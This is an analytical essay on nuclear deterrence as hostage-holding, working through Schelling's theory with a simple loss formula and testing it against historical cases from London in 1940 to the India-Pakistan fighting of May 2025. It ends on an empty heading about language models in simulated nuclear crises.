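Peace movements accused McNamara of trying to make nuclear war acceptable. Schelling replied that people who hate war can't make it less ugly by refusing to think about how to direct it. In 1986 he still denied that the Ann Arbor speech had set out a strategy for fighting a war. According to the summary of GBH's *Interview with Thomas Schelling, 1986* (1986), he thought the speech reflected McNamara's fear of nuclear weapons and his wish to prevent major escalation. This defends McNamara's motives, but a later leader who believed he could control a nuclear war might still take more risks.

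Military hardliners also complained that the doctrine weakened deterrence by making war look less frightening. Schelling answered that nuclear war would still be frightening enough to deter anyone but a desperate enemy. He added that in a crisis, believing a war could be controlled might discourage a government from striking first out of fear.

He is probably right about calm periods, since the example of shelters showed how far the loss has to fall before a strong threat stops working. A crisis is more difficult. In the earlier example, a government has a 0.9 chance of losing 60 to retaliation if it strikes first, and a 0.4 chance of losing 100 to an enemy strike if it waits. It attacks because striking first gains it 20 and adds only 14 to its expected loss. If it believes that an enemy who struck first would spare most of its cities, the 100 might fall to 40. Striking first would then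 add 38 to its expected loss, more than the gain of 20, so it would wait, as Schelling hoped.

But McNamara offered to spare Soviet cities even after a Soviet attack. If that offer cuts the 60 in the same proportion, to 24, striking first adds less than 6. Restraint therefore makes this government safer to deal with only if it expects to fare worse after striking first than after waiting. Schelling overlooks this in his answer, so the hardliners had a stronger point than he allowed.

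Some analysts argued that the doctrine suited only the stronger side, yet depended on the weaker side's cooperation. They reasoned that the Soviets would have to fire at cities if they couldn't win a duel of missiles against missiles. Schelling replied that the Soviets might as well fire at their own cities, since attacking American cities would virtually guarantee the destruction of their own. At most one side can win a contest to disarm the other, but both can gain by keeping their cities. The weaker side needs this more because it can't protect itself any other way.

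The logic is sound, but McNamara had made it hard for the Soviets to see. He announced in the same speech that America would spare their cities and attack their missiles, and a country with fewer missiles had good reason to focus on the threat to them. The Communist Party of the Soviet Union (1962) kept brief notes of a leadership meeting on 1 July, about three weeks after the speech. The notes under McNamara's name read "Strikes not against cities — this is aggressiveness", followed by a suggestion that the aim was to get people used to the idea of nuclear war. At the same meeting, the leaders discussed the schedule of shipments to Cuba, where they were preparing to station missiles.

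Schelling thought Soviet leaders disdained restraint in peacetime because this let them ridicule American strategy and keep the threat of massive retaliation, and they could always change their minds on the brink of war. The notes suggest that their hostility was more than a public pose, since they also expressed it in private. But the notes don't show what they would have done once a war had begun, if Moscow had not been destroyed.

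Shapley (1993), in *Promise and Power*, writes that McNamara began backing away from the policy almost as soon as he had announced it. His troubles began, in her account, with outrage in London and Paris, where people thought Washington wanted to end their independent nuclear forces. By 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that he had "outwardly fallen back" from the policy. He now spoke mostly of assured destruction and of limiting damage to the United States. *Weakening the Belief in General War* (1967), a review of Schelling's book, observed that McNamara no longer wanted an enemy who started a general nuclear war to expect a choice between surrender and devastation.

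## What the argument assumes leaders care about

Holding hostages deters only someone who cares what happens to them. Schelling assumed that governments value their people, and so did McNamara, whose plan to spare Soviet cities offered Soviet leaders nothing unless they wanted those cities to survive. But most of the people who would suffer in a nuclear war have no say in whether to start one. The threat has to deter the few who do, and some of them might expect to survive the war in a bunker.

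### London in 1940

Schelling gives the example of the German air raids on London in 1940. Churchill worried that Londoners might panic. To them the bombs were pure violence, and a frightened clerk might stay home, but Churchill and his ministers saw the bombs as a cause of inefficiency. It made little difference to the war effort whether the clerk missed work because a bomb had hit the railway or because he was too scared to take the train. Schelling writes that fear of "a few casualties" was not going to coerce Churchill.

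Churchill may have wanted Germany to bomb London. Ward Wilson's *The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) describes an argument that some historians have made about August 1940, when German attacks on British airfields were close to breaking the Royal Air Force. After German aircraft bombed London by accident, Churchill sent bombers to Berlin, and Hitler turned the Luftwaffe away from the airfields and against London and other cities. Churchill admitted that he had wanted this change, and the historians infer that he raided Berlin to provoke it.

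If they are right, Churchill used his own capital as a decoy. He could still have cared about Londoners, because losing the air force might have meant losing the country. He also faced a much smaller threat than a nuclear one. Wilson says bombing killed about 60,000 people in Britain over the whole war.

### Splitting the loss in two

In the deterrence condition, (p − q) × L > G, the loss L is whatever the leader himself would count as a loss. It has two parts:

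**L = w × H + R**

H is the harm to the population, and w is the weight the leader gives that harm, from 0 if he ignores it to 1 if he counts it in full. R is the harm to other things he values, such as his rule, his army or his life.

Suppose again that G = 20, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, so that L must be more than 25 to deter a leader. Let H be 100. A leader with w = 0.1 who has nothing else at stake faces a loss of only 10. The threat adds 8 to his expected loss, and he attacks even though he is almost sure that the enemy will destroy his cities. Now suppose retaliation would also cost him his army and his hold on power, so that R = 30. His loss is then 40, the threat adds 32, and he holds back, although he cares no more about his people than before.

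The premise that leaders value their people is therefore stronger than the argument needs. With these numbers, a leader with nothing else to lose is deterred if he gives his people's losses a little over a quarter of their full weight, and a leader with enough else to lose is deterred even if he gives them no weight.

A leader may want his people to survive for several reasons, and w measures only one of them. He may care about them for their own sake, out of affection or a sense of duty. The same feeling makes a favourite daughter a better hostage than an unloved one.

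A leader without any such feeling may still need his people to work, pay taxes, fight and keep him in office, so their deaths would hurt him through R. But he may not need all of them. A ruler whose power rests on the army and the capital could lose a distant province and stay in power. If he lost one city, angry voters or officers might remove him, while the loss of every city might leave nobody to remove him but also very little for him to rule.

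A leader may also fear losing the state, by which he may mean its independence, its institutions or the cause it stands for. This fear can conflict with affection for its people, since a patriot may sacrifice a great many of them to save his country, as Churchill perhaps did. If a leader thinks the state is already doomed, a threat to destroy it no longer deters him, even if most of the population is still alive.

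A full nuclear attack would destroy the people, the government and the state together, so it should deter a leader who cares about any of them. A smaller attack might destroy only one, so whether it deters him depends largely on which one he cares about.

### Whether bombing cities moves governments

Strategists assume that noncombatant deaths influence leaders' decisions about war and surrender. Ward Wilson thinks they never checked this premise, and he finds very little evidence for it.

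Wilson argues that military thinkers had already twice overestimated what bombing cities would achieve. Before the First World War, experts warned that air raids on London would paralyse the country. Between the wars, the Italian general Giulio Douhet predicted that people under bombardment would rise up and demand peace before their army and navy had time to mobilise. In the Second World War, bombing killed an estimated 570,000 people in Germany, but economic output there kept rising until August 1944. American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities between March and August 1945. Wilson cites the historian Richard Frank, who found only two recorded remarks about the bombing by any of the six men who ran the Japanese government, one in May and one at the August meeting where they discussed surrender.

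Hiroshima is the usual counterexample. Schelling thought the political target of the bomb was the survivors in Tokyo. Wilson argues that the Soviet Union's entry into the war moved them, and that they later credited the bomb because it gave them an honourable excuse. He also denies that nuclear weapons make older cases irrelevant, since killing someone is murder whatever the weapon. He therefore cites Genghis Khan, who destroyed several cities of the Khwarazmian empire in Central Asia in 1220 and still met resistance three years into the war, and Magdeburg, which burned in 1631, seventeen years before the Thirty Years War ended.

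In *Nuclear Myth-Busting*, a set of letters the same journal published in reply, the policy analyst Philipp Bleek objected that Wilson had picked a biased sample. If a city has burned, any threat meant to prevent the war has already failed. The most important cases are those in which somebody considered attacking and decided against it, and these leave few traces. Wilson agreed that they would be the ideal evidence but said it was almost impossible to get, partly because leaders who give in to a threat rarely admit it.

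Derrin Culp made a more damaging objection in *A Critical Examination of “The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence”* (2012). Wilson treats refusing to surrender and refusing to be deterred as the same thing, although they are different decisions made at different times.

In the formula, a leader with w = 0.5 and R = 0 who is considering starting a war would gain 20 from it, but the threat to his cities adds 40 to his expected loss, so he keeps the peace. If the same leader is losing a war, surrender could mean losing his state and perhaps his life, a loss of 90. The threat to his cities still adds only 40, so he keeps fighting even as they are destroyed. Someone who studied only the second decision might conclude that threats to cities never influence him.

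Culp also looked into Wilson's two oldest cases. The Khwarazmian shahs had ruled their Persian subjects for little more than a decade, mostly by exploiting them, and the shah fled west when Genghis Khan appeared. At Magdeburg, the Habsburg emperor's own troops were the besiegers, so pity for the city was unlikely to make him give up the war. These are good examples of rulers who didn't mind losing the people who died, but they aren't evidence of how a ruler who did mind would act.

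Japan is harder to explain away. If its leaders had cared greatly about the dead but thought surrender worse, we would expect them to have talked about the dead more than twice. Culp replies that by 1945 Japan had already lost more than a million soldiers, and that the fire raids killed between 150,000 and 250,000 people over five months. He asks what the government would have done if a single bomb had killed 700,000 people in Tokyo just after Pearl Harbor, and nobody knows the answer. A larger H can make up for a small w only up to a point. If w is 0.1 and nothing else is at stake, H would have to rise above 250, and a country may not have that many people to lose.

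At least one case supports the other side. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist who wrote the other letter, says that Iraqi attacks on Iranian cities from 1985 to 1988 had a profound effect on Iran's leaders and contributed to their decision to accept a ceasefire. The attacks, which used some 520 missiles as well as aircraft, were small by the standards of the Second World War. But Iran's leaders had other reasons to stop after eight years of fighting.

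Wilson's evidence rules out the idea that governments will do almost anything to save civilian lives. It's much weaker against the hostage argument, which assumes only that a government cares enough about those lives to give up the gains from starting a war.

### What Soviet officers remembered

Around the end of the Cold War, researchers for BDM, a Pentagon contractor, interviewed former Soviet officers and officials about how their government had thought about nuclear war. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains the records of these interviews. The most useful witness on this subject is General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990.

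In September 1992 Danilevich described an exercise held twenty years earlier, which the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, had attended. The General Staff briefed them on what its computer models predicted after an American first strike:

- 80 million Soviet citizens would be dead.
- The armed forces would have a thousandth of their previous strength.
- The country would have lost 85 percent of its industrial capacity.
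- Lethal radiation would cover the European part of the Soviet Union.

Danilevich said that both men were visibly terrified. The exercise included three real launches of missiles with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev was supposed to press the button. He turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, several times for assurance that nothing would really happen: "Andrei Antonovich, are you sure this is just an exercise?"

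Danilevich had told a shorter version in December 1990, saying that Brezhnev became agitated in exercises and trembled if he had to decide about using nuclear weapons. The two accounts agree, but both come from him. The interviewer worked from notes the first time and from a tape the second. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, which introduces the documents, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) note that BDM's own analysts recognised the usual problems of oral history, including selective memory and the passage of time. Andrew Marshall, the study's sponsor at the Pentagon, also had doubts, though mainly about its claims that the arms industry had driven the Soviet build-up.

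If the story is accurate, it is strong evidence that Brezhnev dreaded nuclear war, but it can't show what he dreaded losing. The briefing covered dead citizens, a ruined army and a ruined economy together, so his terror might have come from w × H or from R. He may also have been afraid for himself. And he trembled when he had to launch Soviet missiles in answer to an attack, which may mean that he shrank from killing Americans. In that case the story also bears on p, since such reluctance makes retaliation less likely. Danilevich said that in practice "you might not find the man who will press that button," though he thought that Khrushchev would have pressed it.

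Danilevich's account of what finally persuaded the General Staff is mostly about the Soviet state. By the 1980s the General Staff had concluded that even if a Soviet first strike destroyed 90 percent of American weapons, the rest would be enough to "put that state to death". The officers also worried about irreversible damage to the environment. In the early 1980s, when Fidel Castro was urging Moscow to take a harder line, including possible nuclear strikes, they explained to him what a Soviet attack on the United States would do to Cuba's environment, and his position changed considerably. He may have been thinking of Cubans, of his revolution or of both.

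The interviews also show that leaders can only respond to the harm they know about. After the 1972 exercise, somebody judged the study's summary too bad for morale, and it was never released. In later studies, the modellers assumed that more warheads would miss or fail to explode, which made the results easier to accept. Danilevich said this sustained a willingness to fight a nuclear war until the early or mid-1980s. H in the formula therefore has to be the harm the leader expects, and his own staff may have led him to expect too little.

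### American targets since the 1970s

American governments have increasingly said that they threaten what enemy leaders value. According to Tertrais, officials have said publicly since the early 1970s that the United States does not target populations "per se". He explains that most nuclear powers now talk about unacceptable damage, or an adversary's most valued assets, because they think a hostile government would care mainly about its own survival.

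The change was less sudden than it sounds, because American plans already covered many targets besides cities when officials began disowning city attacks. Strategic Air Command's first war plan, in 1948, aimed mainly at killing people, according to a history that Wilson quotes. But Culp reports evidence that American planners didn't concentrate on destroying Soviet cities even in the first three decades of the nuclear age.

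Weapons that can reach leaders in their bunkers may deter them, but may also frighten them into firing first, a drawback that threatening cities doesn't have. Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear targeting, PD-59, was part of a policy meant to make retaliation more believable. According to a summary of interviews that Scarry quotes, Soviet military leaders saw the directive as a plan for a surprise first strike to kill the Soviet leadership.

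The legal language came later, in 2013, when the Obama administration announced that all nuclear plans must follow the law of armed conflict and that the United States "will not intentionally target civilian populations or civilian objects". The latest published guidance, the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), keeps that commitment to the law of armed conflict, according to Arms Control Today. It summarises classified guidance that President Biden reportedly issued in April 2024, which Mount and Kristensen (2024), in *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*, count as the fourth revision since the Cold War.

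*The Biden Administration's Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance* (Schneider, 2025) quotes the guidance's central instruction to "hold at risk what adversaries value most". This is the logic of hostage-taking, though the instruction doesn't specify who or what the hostages are. Under the guidance, the United States also keeps the ability to attack enemy nuclear forces, for the separate purpose of reducing an adversary's ability to use them. A leader may be afraid to lose a missile in its silo, which would make it a hostage, but destroying it before he can fire it is brute force.

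The Trump administration is now rewriting the guidance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes plans to give tactical weapons and limited strikes a larger role, and possibly to put less emphasis on destroying enemy nuclear forces. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, argued in August that American options should be in proportion to what the country has at stake in a regional war, which may be much less than its survival.

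The deterrence condition gives some support to this idea. In an earlier example, a threatened loss of 100 fails to deter a gain of 20 if the enemy thinks the loss only 25 percent likely. A threatened loss of 30 does deter him if he thinks it 90 percent likely when he acts and 10 percent likely when he holds back, because acting then adds 24 to his expected loss. Putting less emphasis on disarming strikes should also lower q, since the enemy would have less reason to fear one. But these figures describe a threat meant to prevent a war, and a president who has small weapons at hand may also be readier to use them. Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley made this objection on 24 November in a letter urging the Pentagon to drop the plans, in which they called tactical weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction" (Wilkins 2026, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical”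 Nuclear Weapons*).

### Sagan's proposal

The political scientist Scott Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, wants deterrence to stop relying on threats to kill civilians. He would instead threaten an enemy's military power and senior leaders, using conventional weapons wherever they would suffice. He would also renounce attacks on enemy civilians, even after an enemy had killed American civilians. He argues partly on moral grounds. The United States doesn't respond to the torture of Americans by torturing prisoners, and he sees no better excuse for killing millions of people because their government has killed American civilians.

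Sagan also thinks his policy would deter better. A dictator with no cabinet or politburo to restrain him may care little about his people, but he is likely to care about his army, his grip on power and his life. Sagan adds that enemies may dismiss a threat against cities as a bluff, and that American officers are less likely to balk at a lawful plan. In the terms used here, he expects to raise both R and p while giving up most of w × H.

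Washington already makes a threat of this kind against North Korea. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, it warned that any North Korean nuclear attack would bring "the end of that regime". But a leader may try to escape such a threat by sheltering in a deep bunker. Culp notes that the Clinton and Bush administrations sponsored research on nuclear weapons that could reach such bunkers, because some officials believed certain leaders would fear only for their own lives.

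Sagan concedes that aiming at leaders could make them fear a decapitating attack. He accepts the risk and argues that such targeting can't be as destabilising as critics say, because the United States has always targeted enemy leaders. This is his weakest argument, because the practice may have been dangerous all along, and the Soviet reaction to PD-59 suggests that it was.

Suppose the leader with w = 0.1 and R = 30 thinks there is a 0.5 chance of an attack on him and his army even if he does nothing, while the other probabilities stay the same. The threat to R then adds 0.4 × 30 = 12 to his expected loss from attacking, and the threat to his people adds another 8. The total of 20 is no more than his gain, so the threat no longer deters him. Sagan's policy therefore requires strong assurance that a leader who does not attack will not be attacked, which is difficult to give with weapons designed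 to kill him.

Fear of such an attack can also lead a government to arrange for retaliation that does not depend on its leaders. The Soviet Union worked on a system, later nicknamed the Dead Hand, that would launch missiles automatically when sensors detected a nuclear strike. Danilevich told BDM that the General Staff had found the idea too dangerous and stopped the work. Other witnesses said the automatic system existed but would be switched on only in a crisis.

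### Hostages nobody aims at

Suppose the United States adopts Sagan's policy and aims only at bases, command posts and bunkers. Many of these are near cities, and strikes on them would kill people who live there. Those people are still hostages if their leader values them and knows that they will live if he holds back and die if he attacks. He then has the same reason for restraint whether or not the United States means to kill them. If he doesn't value them at all, the same strikes would kill them, but the prospect of their deaths would not deter him.

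The attacker's intention still matters legally and to the victims' claim against him. A critic told Sagan privately that reducing harm to civilians would weaken deterrence. Sagan answered that the United States can't call the harm collateral if it uses that harm to deter. One way to test a government's intention is to ask whether it would be pleased if the civilians moved away from a targeted base. A planner who cares only about the base should welcome the move, while one who is counting on the civilians' deaths to frighten the enemy would have to find another target.

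More accurate weapons make this a practical question. In 1960, the missile on American submarines carried a 600-kiloton warhead and had an even chance of landing more than a mile from its target. The B61-12, a bomb that American and NATO aircraft now carry, has at least an even chance of landing within 100 feet, and its lowest setting has about 2 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's explosive power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that precision cuts the harm to civilians from 100 to 20 and leaves everything else the same:

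| Leader | w | H | R | Extra expected loss | Result when the gain is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares little for his people, fears for his rule | 0.1 | 100 | 30 | 32 | Deters |
| The same leader, most civilians spared | 0.1 | 20 | 30 | 25.6 | Deters |
| Cares only for his people | 1 | 100 | 0 | 80 | Deters |
| The same leader, most civilians spared | 1 | 20 | 0 | 16 | Fails |

Sagan has in mind a leader who cares little about his people's lives. Sparing civilians would barely weaken deterrence against such a leader, but it would weaken deterrence against one who cares only about his people. Few leaders are like that, but a government that doesn't know what its opponent values may want to keep the threat to cities in reserve.

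Wilson doubts that governments would keep a promise to spare civilians. Revenge has often played a large part in war, and he expects it to do so in a nuclear one, whatever officials said beforehand. An enemy that shares his doubts will still regard its own cities as hostages. The Soviet Union made no such promise in the 1970s. Danilevich said it would have aimed its retaliatory strikes at cities, because the American missiles would already have left their silos by then.

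## Whether fear of retaliation explains the absence of nuclear war

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow wrote on the front page of the New York Times that nuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers cut their arsenals drastically. Schelling recalled in his December 2005 Nobel lecture that nobody seemed to find this extravagant.

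According to the hostage account, there has been no nuclear war because each government feared for its own cities. But governments may also have come to regard nuclear weapons as something nobody uses, or they may have been lucky.

### Korea as evidence

Schelling's own example of violence held in reserve was the Korean War. In *Arms and Influence*, he describes both sides as fighting all-out, but within remarkable limits. Nobody used nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union officially stayed out, though Soviet pilots flew in secret. The Americans did not attack Chinese territory, and their enemies did not attack Japan, ships at sea or even the airfields in the south. He thought the threat of far worse violence against civilians had kept the war within these limits.

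During the Korean War, the nuclear threat came almost entirely from the United States. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb only in 1949, and China had none until 1964. American leaders had reason to fear a wider war with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet army could have done much of the damage in such a war without nuclear weapons. Korea shows that governments can observe limits in a bloody war, but it is weak evidence that mutual hostage-holding produced those limits.

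Some of the limits look more like the rules of a game. Schelling said in his Nobel lecture that Chinese aircraft flying from Manchuria to bomb American targets touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way, so that the raids would count as coming from Korea. Touching down did nothing to protect the Americans, and it mattered only because both sides recognised the same limit.

### A tradition of non-use

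Schelling gave much of the credit for the absence of nuclear war to a taboo that set nuclear weapons apart from all others. He took the word from John Foster Dulles, who said in October 1953, "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo." In March 1955 President Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Schelling thought Eisenhower was trying to dispel the taboo. By September 1964 President Johnson was defending it, saying that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and that no nation had used a nuclear weapon against another for "19 peril-filled years".

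The nineteen years without nuclear use impressed Schelling most. Each further year strengthens the convention, because a government that used nuclear weapons would be breaking a longer precedent. The convention also covers small nuclear weapons. By the end of the Eisenhower administration, some were less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, but using one would still have crossed the line, and nobody could say where the fighting would stop. In the 1970s somebody proposed generating electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts dismiss the idea without argument, as if the objections were too obvious to mention.

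In the deterrence condition, the convention lowers G, the gain from attacking. If a nuclear attack would bring a military gain of 20, but breaking the convention would bring losses of 25 through lost allies, a damaged reputation and a more dangerous future, G is −5. A leader who takes these losses into account holds back even if nobody can retaliate.

The Korean War came too early for much of this. Some aversion already existed, since the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to beg President Truman not to use the bomb there. But Schelling didn't recall anyone in the American government worrying about breaking a tradition of non-use.

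### Opponents who could not retaliate

The two explanations lead to different predictions when the opponent has no nuclear weapons and no ally that would use them on its behalf. Here p is close to zero, so fear of nuclear retaliation should not restrain anyone. In his lecture, Schelling mentions several wars that nearly meet these conditions.

| War | Who held back | Nuclear weapons on the other side | How much fear of nuclear retaliation could explain |
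|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | United States | A few, held by the Soviet Union | Some |
| Vietnam | United States | Held by North Vietnam's allies | Some |
| Middle East, 1973 | Israel | Held by Egypt's Soviet ally | Some |
| Afghanistan, 1979–89 | Soviet Union | Held by the rebels' American backers | Very little |
| Falklands, 1982 | Britain | None | Nothing |

The Falklands case is the clearest but least impressive, since Britain won without nuclear weapons and could hardly have liberated the islands with them. Afghanistan is better evidence because the Soviet Union fought there for nine years and left without winning, yet Schelling never heard any public discussion of whether it might use nuclear weapons to avoid the humiliation. He thought that forty years earlier people would have expected Soviet leaders to have no inhibition about using them.

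These wars show that fear of retaliation can't fully explain why nuclear weapons weren't used. They don't prove that the taboo explains the rest, because guerrillas scattered through mountains make poor nuclear targets, and a government may decide against using a weapon simply because it wouldn't help.

Schelling attributed restraint toward countries without nuclear weapons to the taboo against using them. He said the superpowers' restraint toward each other was "differently motivated", because each expected retaliation. He also thought the taboo could break. If Iraqi chemical weapons had devastated American forces in 1991 and the president had thought it essential to escalate, Schelling was confident that the military would have chosen battlefield nuclear weapons.

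### Luck and the Cuban crisis

McNamara, who was defense secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, later said in the documentary *The Fog of War* that Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been rational and that only luck had prevented a nuclear war. He also said the United States and the Soviet Union had come within a "hair's breadth" of war on three occasions. Scarry quotes him to challenge the assumption that rational leaders will not blunder into destroying each other. If McNamara was right, the peaceful outcome is weak evidence that deterrence works.

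In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling accepted that accidental war becomes more likely in a crisis, but asked, "is not this mechanism itself a kind of deterrent threat?" Leaders who know they may lose control of events have a reason to avoid confrontations and to end them quickly. Weiner (2023) notes that Cold War histories often credit this danger, the "threat that left something to chance", with the absence of direct war between the superpowers. The Cuban crisis gives the idea some support, since both leaders backed away.

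But most of McNamara's point still holds. The danger can keep frightening well-informed leaders only if it is real. Suppose each crisis carries a 5 percent chance of war, which is enough to make both governments settle. The chance of getting through ten such crises without a war is about 60 percent. So even if fear ended all ten, the world would still have needed luck to avoid war.

### Butler's two charges

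General Lee Butler, who commanded American strategic nuclear forces from 1991 to 1994 and had helped plan attacks on some 12,000 targets, later rejected nuclear deterrence. His 1998 speech to the National Press Club in Washington, *The Risks of Nuclear Deterrence*, called for the abolition of nuclear weapons. In the text that the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation published as *National Press Club*, he says that deterrence rested on "unprovable assertions" and required Americans to understand almost perfectly an enemy they hardly knew. Soviet leaders, whose country had survived repeated invasions, had concluded that a nuclear war might be forced on them and that they must not lose it.

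Butler was right that nobody can prove deterrence kept the peace, but nor can anyone prove that the peace would have lasted without it, and governments had to choose a policy anyway. In the same speech, he granted that nuclear weapons "summoned great caution" between the superpowers, and so conceded much of what Schelling's argument needed. Their remaining disagreement is over whether the caution was worth the risk. On that question the lack of proof does count against deterrence, because a mistake could kill hundreds of millions of people.

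Scarry, who took up Butler's case in 2024, is too sweeping in writing that Butler's speech does not seem to have produced any public counterstatement in defence of the doctrine. After Butler first called for abolition, in December 1996, a Senate committee held hearings on nuclear deterrence, and its chairman called deterrence "ripe for review" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 105-159*). The controversy was large enough for Helwich (2011) to make it one of four case studies in a dissertation on public argument about nuclear weapons.

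Eight weeks after the 1998 speech, Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, defended deterrence before senators. In *Statement On Nuclear Deterrence*, Bailey (1998) argued that nobody could verify abolition, and that a country hiding even a small force would gain an enormous advantage over those that had disarmed. She also opposed taking missiles off alert, which Butler favoured, because in a crisis both sides might race to make their missiles ready again, and neither would know whether the other meant to stop there. These are serious objections to Butler's remedy, but they provide little evidence about whether deterrence had worked.

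Butler's second charge was that a force built for retaliation looks like one built to strike first. A country wants many weapons and several ways of delivering them to be sure it can retaliate under the worst conditions. A suspicious enemy sees a force that could disarm it, and builds more weapons of its own. Scarry supports this with a list of the signs that led Soviet commanders to expect an American first strike. The list includes the MX, an accurate missile with multiple warheads, and the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet command posts with little warning.

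Schelling would have worried about the same weapons, since they threaten the enemy's ability to retaliate. A well-hidden missile that can hit only cities doesn't threaten that ability. Scarry argues that even a force of such missiles would look to an enemy like preparation for a first strike, but she doesn't explain how it could disarm anyone. Butler's charge is therefore much stronger against the arsenal that the United States built than against the one Schelling recommended. It still matters to Schelling's argument, because Butler had watched from the inside as military services and weapons designers used the word "deterrence" to justify almost anything they wanted. Schelling's theory is safe only with certain kinds of weapons, so it is less reassuring if governments that adopt it keep buying other kinds.

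### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 terrorists killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck nine sites there on 7 May. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) counts the fighting that followed as only the third case of serious, deadly hostilities between two nuclear states, after the Soviet-Chinese clashes of 1969 and the Kargil war between India and Pakistan in 1999. India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan for the first time, Pakistan fired ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, and both sides attacked with drones.

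The limits on the fighting between India and Pakistan resembled those in the Korean War. No piloted aircraft appears to have entered the other country's airspace, ground troops exchanged fire only in and around Kashmir, and neither army tried to keep new territory. Fewer than 200 people seem to have died. But India also attacked air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks arms and wars. Its director, Karim Haggag, listed the conflict among events "challenging nuclear deterrence logic". The conflict does challenge the belief that nuclear states never fight each other, but Schelling's bargain covered only an attempt to destroy the other country, which neither side made.

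It is harder to say whether fear of retaliation set the limits. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, examined five crises between 2001 and 2025 and found no public evidence that Pakistan had begun preparing to use nuclear weapons in any of them. Neither India nor Pakistan keeps its weapons ready to fire, so using them would take several steps. Yusuf and Zeb describe the missile tests and warnings as "noise", meant largely to get Washington to restrain India. In the first crisis, after an attack on the Indian parliament in December 2001, India mobilised nearly 800,000 troops. The American secretary of state, Colin Powell, assured Pakistan that India would not attack, and Pakistan cracked down on militants, which let India save face.

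Yusuf is a former national security adviser of Pakistan, and he and Zeb focus mainly on Pakistan's conduct, so their picture of a restrained Pakistan deserves some caution. But *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), by the British think tank BASIC, also attributes the end of the 2025 fighting to outside mediators, existing confidence-building measures and accounts of events that let both governments claim success.

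However, American mediators may have acted partly out of fear of nuclear war, even if India and Pakistan were not planning one. Vice President Vance had called the conflict "none of our business", but he telephoned the Indian prime minister on 9 May after American officials received alarming intelligence. President Trump said in his 2026 State of the Union address that without American efforts the conflict "would have been a nuclear war" (quoted in *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026)). According to the Stimson Center's account, nuclear war was not imminent.

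Indian officials have spoken of hostages more bluntly than Schelling did. On 30 December 2002, after the crisis of 2001–02 had ended, Pakistan's leader, General Musharraf, said that Pakistan would not have responded to an Indian invasion with a conventional war. India's defence minister, George Fernandes, replied that India could "take a bomb or two or more", but that after its response "there will be no Pakistan". The reply shows that an Indian minister understood the threat, but it came too late to have ended the crisis.

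Chance also played a part in 2025. India's former defence chief, General Anil Chauhan, has said that an Indian drone sent to find radars near Sargodha may have accidentally hit the nuclear site at Kirana Hills (The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor*, 2026). Pakistan could have mistaken such a hit for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. SIPRI had already warned that strikes on nuclear-related sites, combined with false reports, "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis" (ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis*).

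Other recent wars resemble the cases in Schelling's lecture. SIPRI (2026) counts six armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from three the year before. In one, Israel and the United States fought Iran. In another, Russia and North Korea fought Ukraine. Russia was still firing its nuclear-capable Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in May 2026, but has used it there only with conventional warheads. Neither Iran nor Ukraine had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. But Israel and the United States could do great damage to Iran without nuclear weapons, and Russia had to consider Ukraine's nuclear-armed supporters, so neither war shows the effect of the taboo alone.

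### Why the record fits several explanations

When two causes are each strong enough to prevent something, its absence doesn't show which one prevented it. Suppose a leader would gain 20 from a nuclear attack, but would face an expected loss of 80 from retaliation and another 25 from breaking the convention against using nuclear weapons. Either loss outweighs the gain, so he would hold back even if only one of them applied.

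The record is also less informative about risk than its length suggests. Two rival powers have had nuclear weapons since 1949, about 77 years. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 in 1,000 every year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been 93 percent. If it had been 1 in 100 every year, the chance would still have been 46 percent. So the absence of nuclear war favours the lower estimate by only about two to one. It does count heavily against predictions like Snow's, since with a 1 in 10 chance every year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war this long would have been only about 1 in 3,000.

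Governments' preparations for war can reveal more than the absence of war does. Throughout the 1960s the Soviet Union officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear. Yet it spent heavily on aircraft for dropping conventional bombs, which would have been useless in a war that was bound to go nuclear. Schelling took this as evidence that Soviet planners wanted to keep such a war non-nuclear. The spending makes it hard to attribute their restraint to luck alone, but they would have had reason to buy the same aircraft whether they feared retaliation against Leningrad or simply thought that nuclear weapons should not be used.

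## How language models respond to nuclear threats in simulated crises

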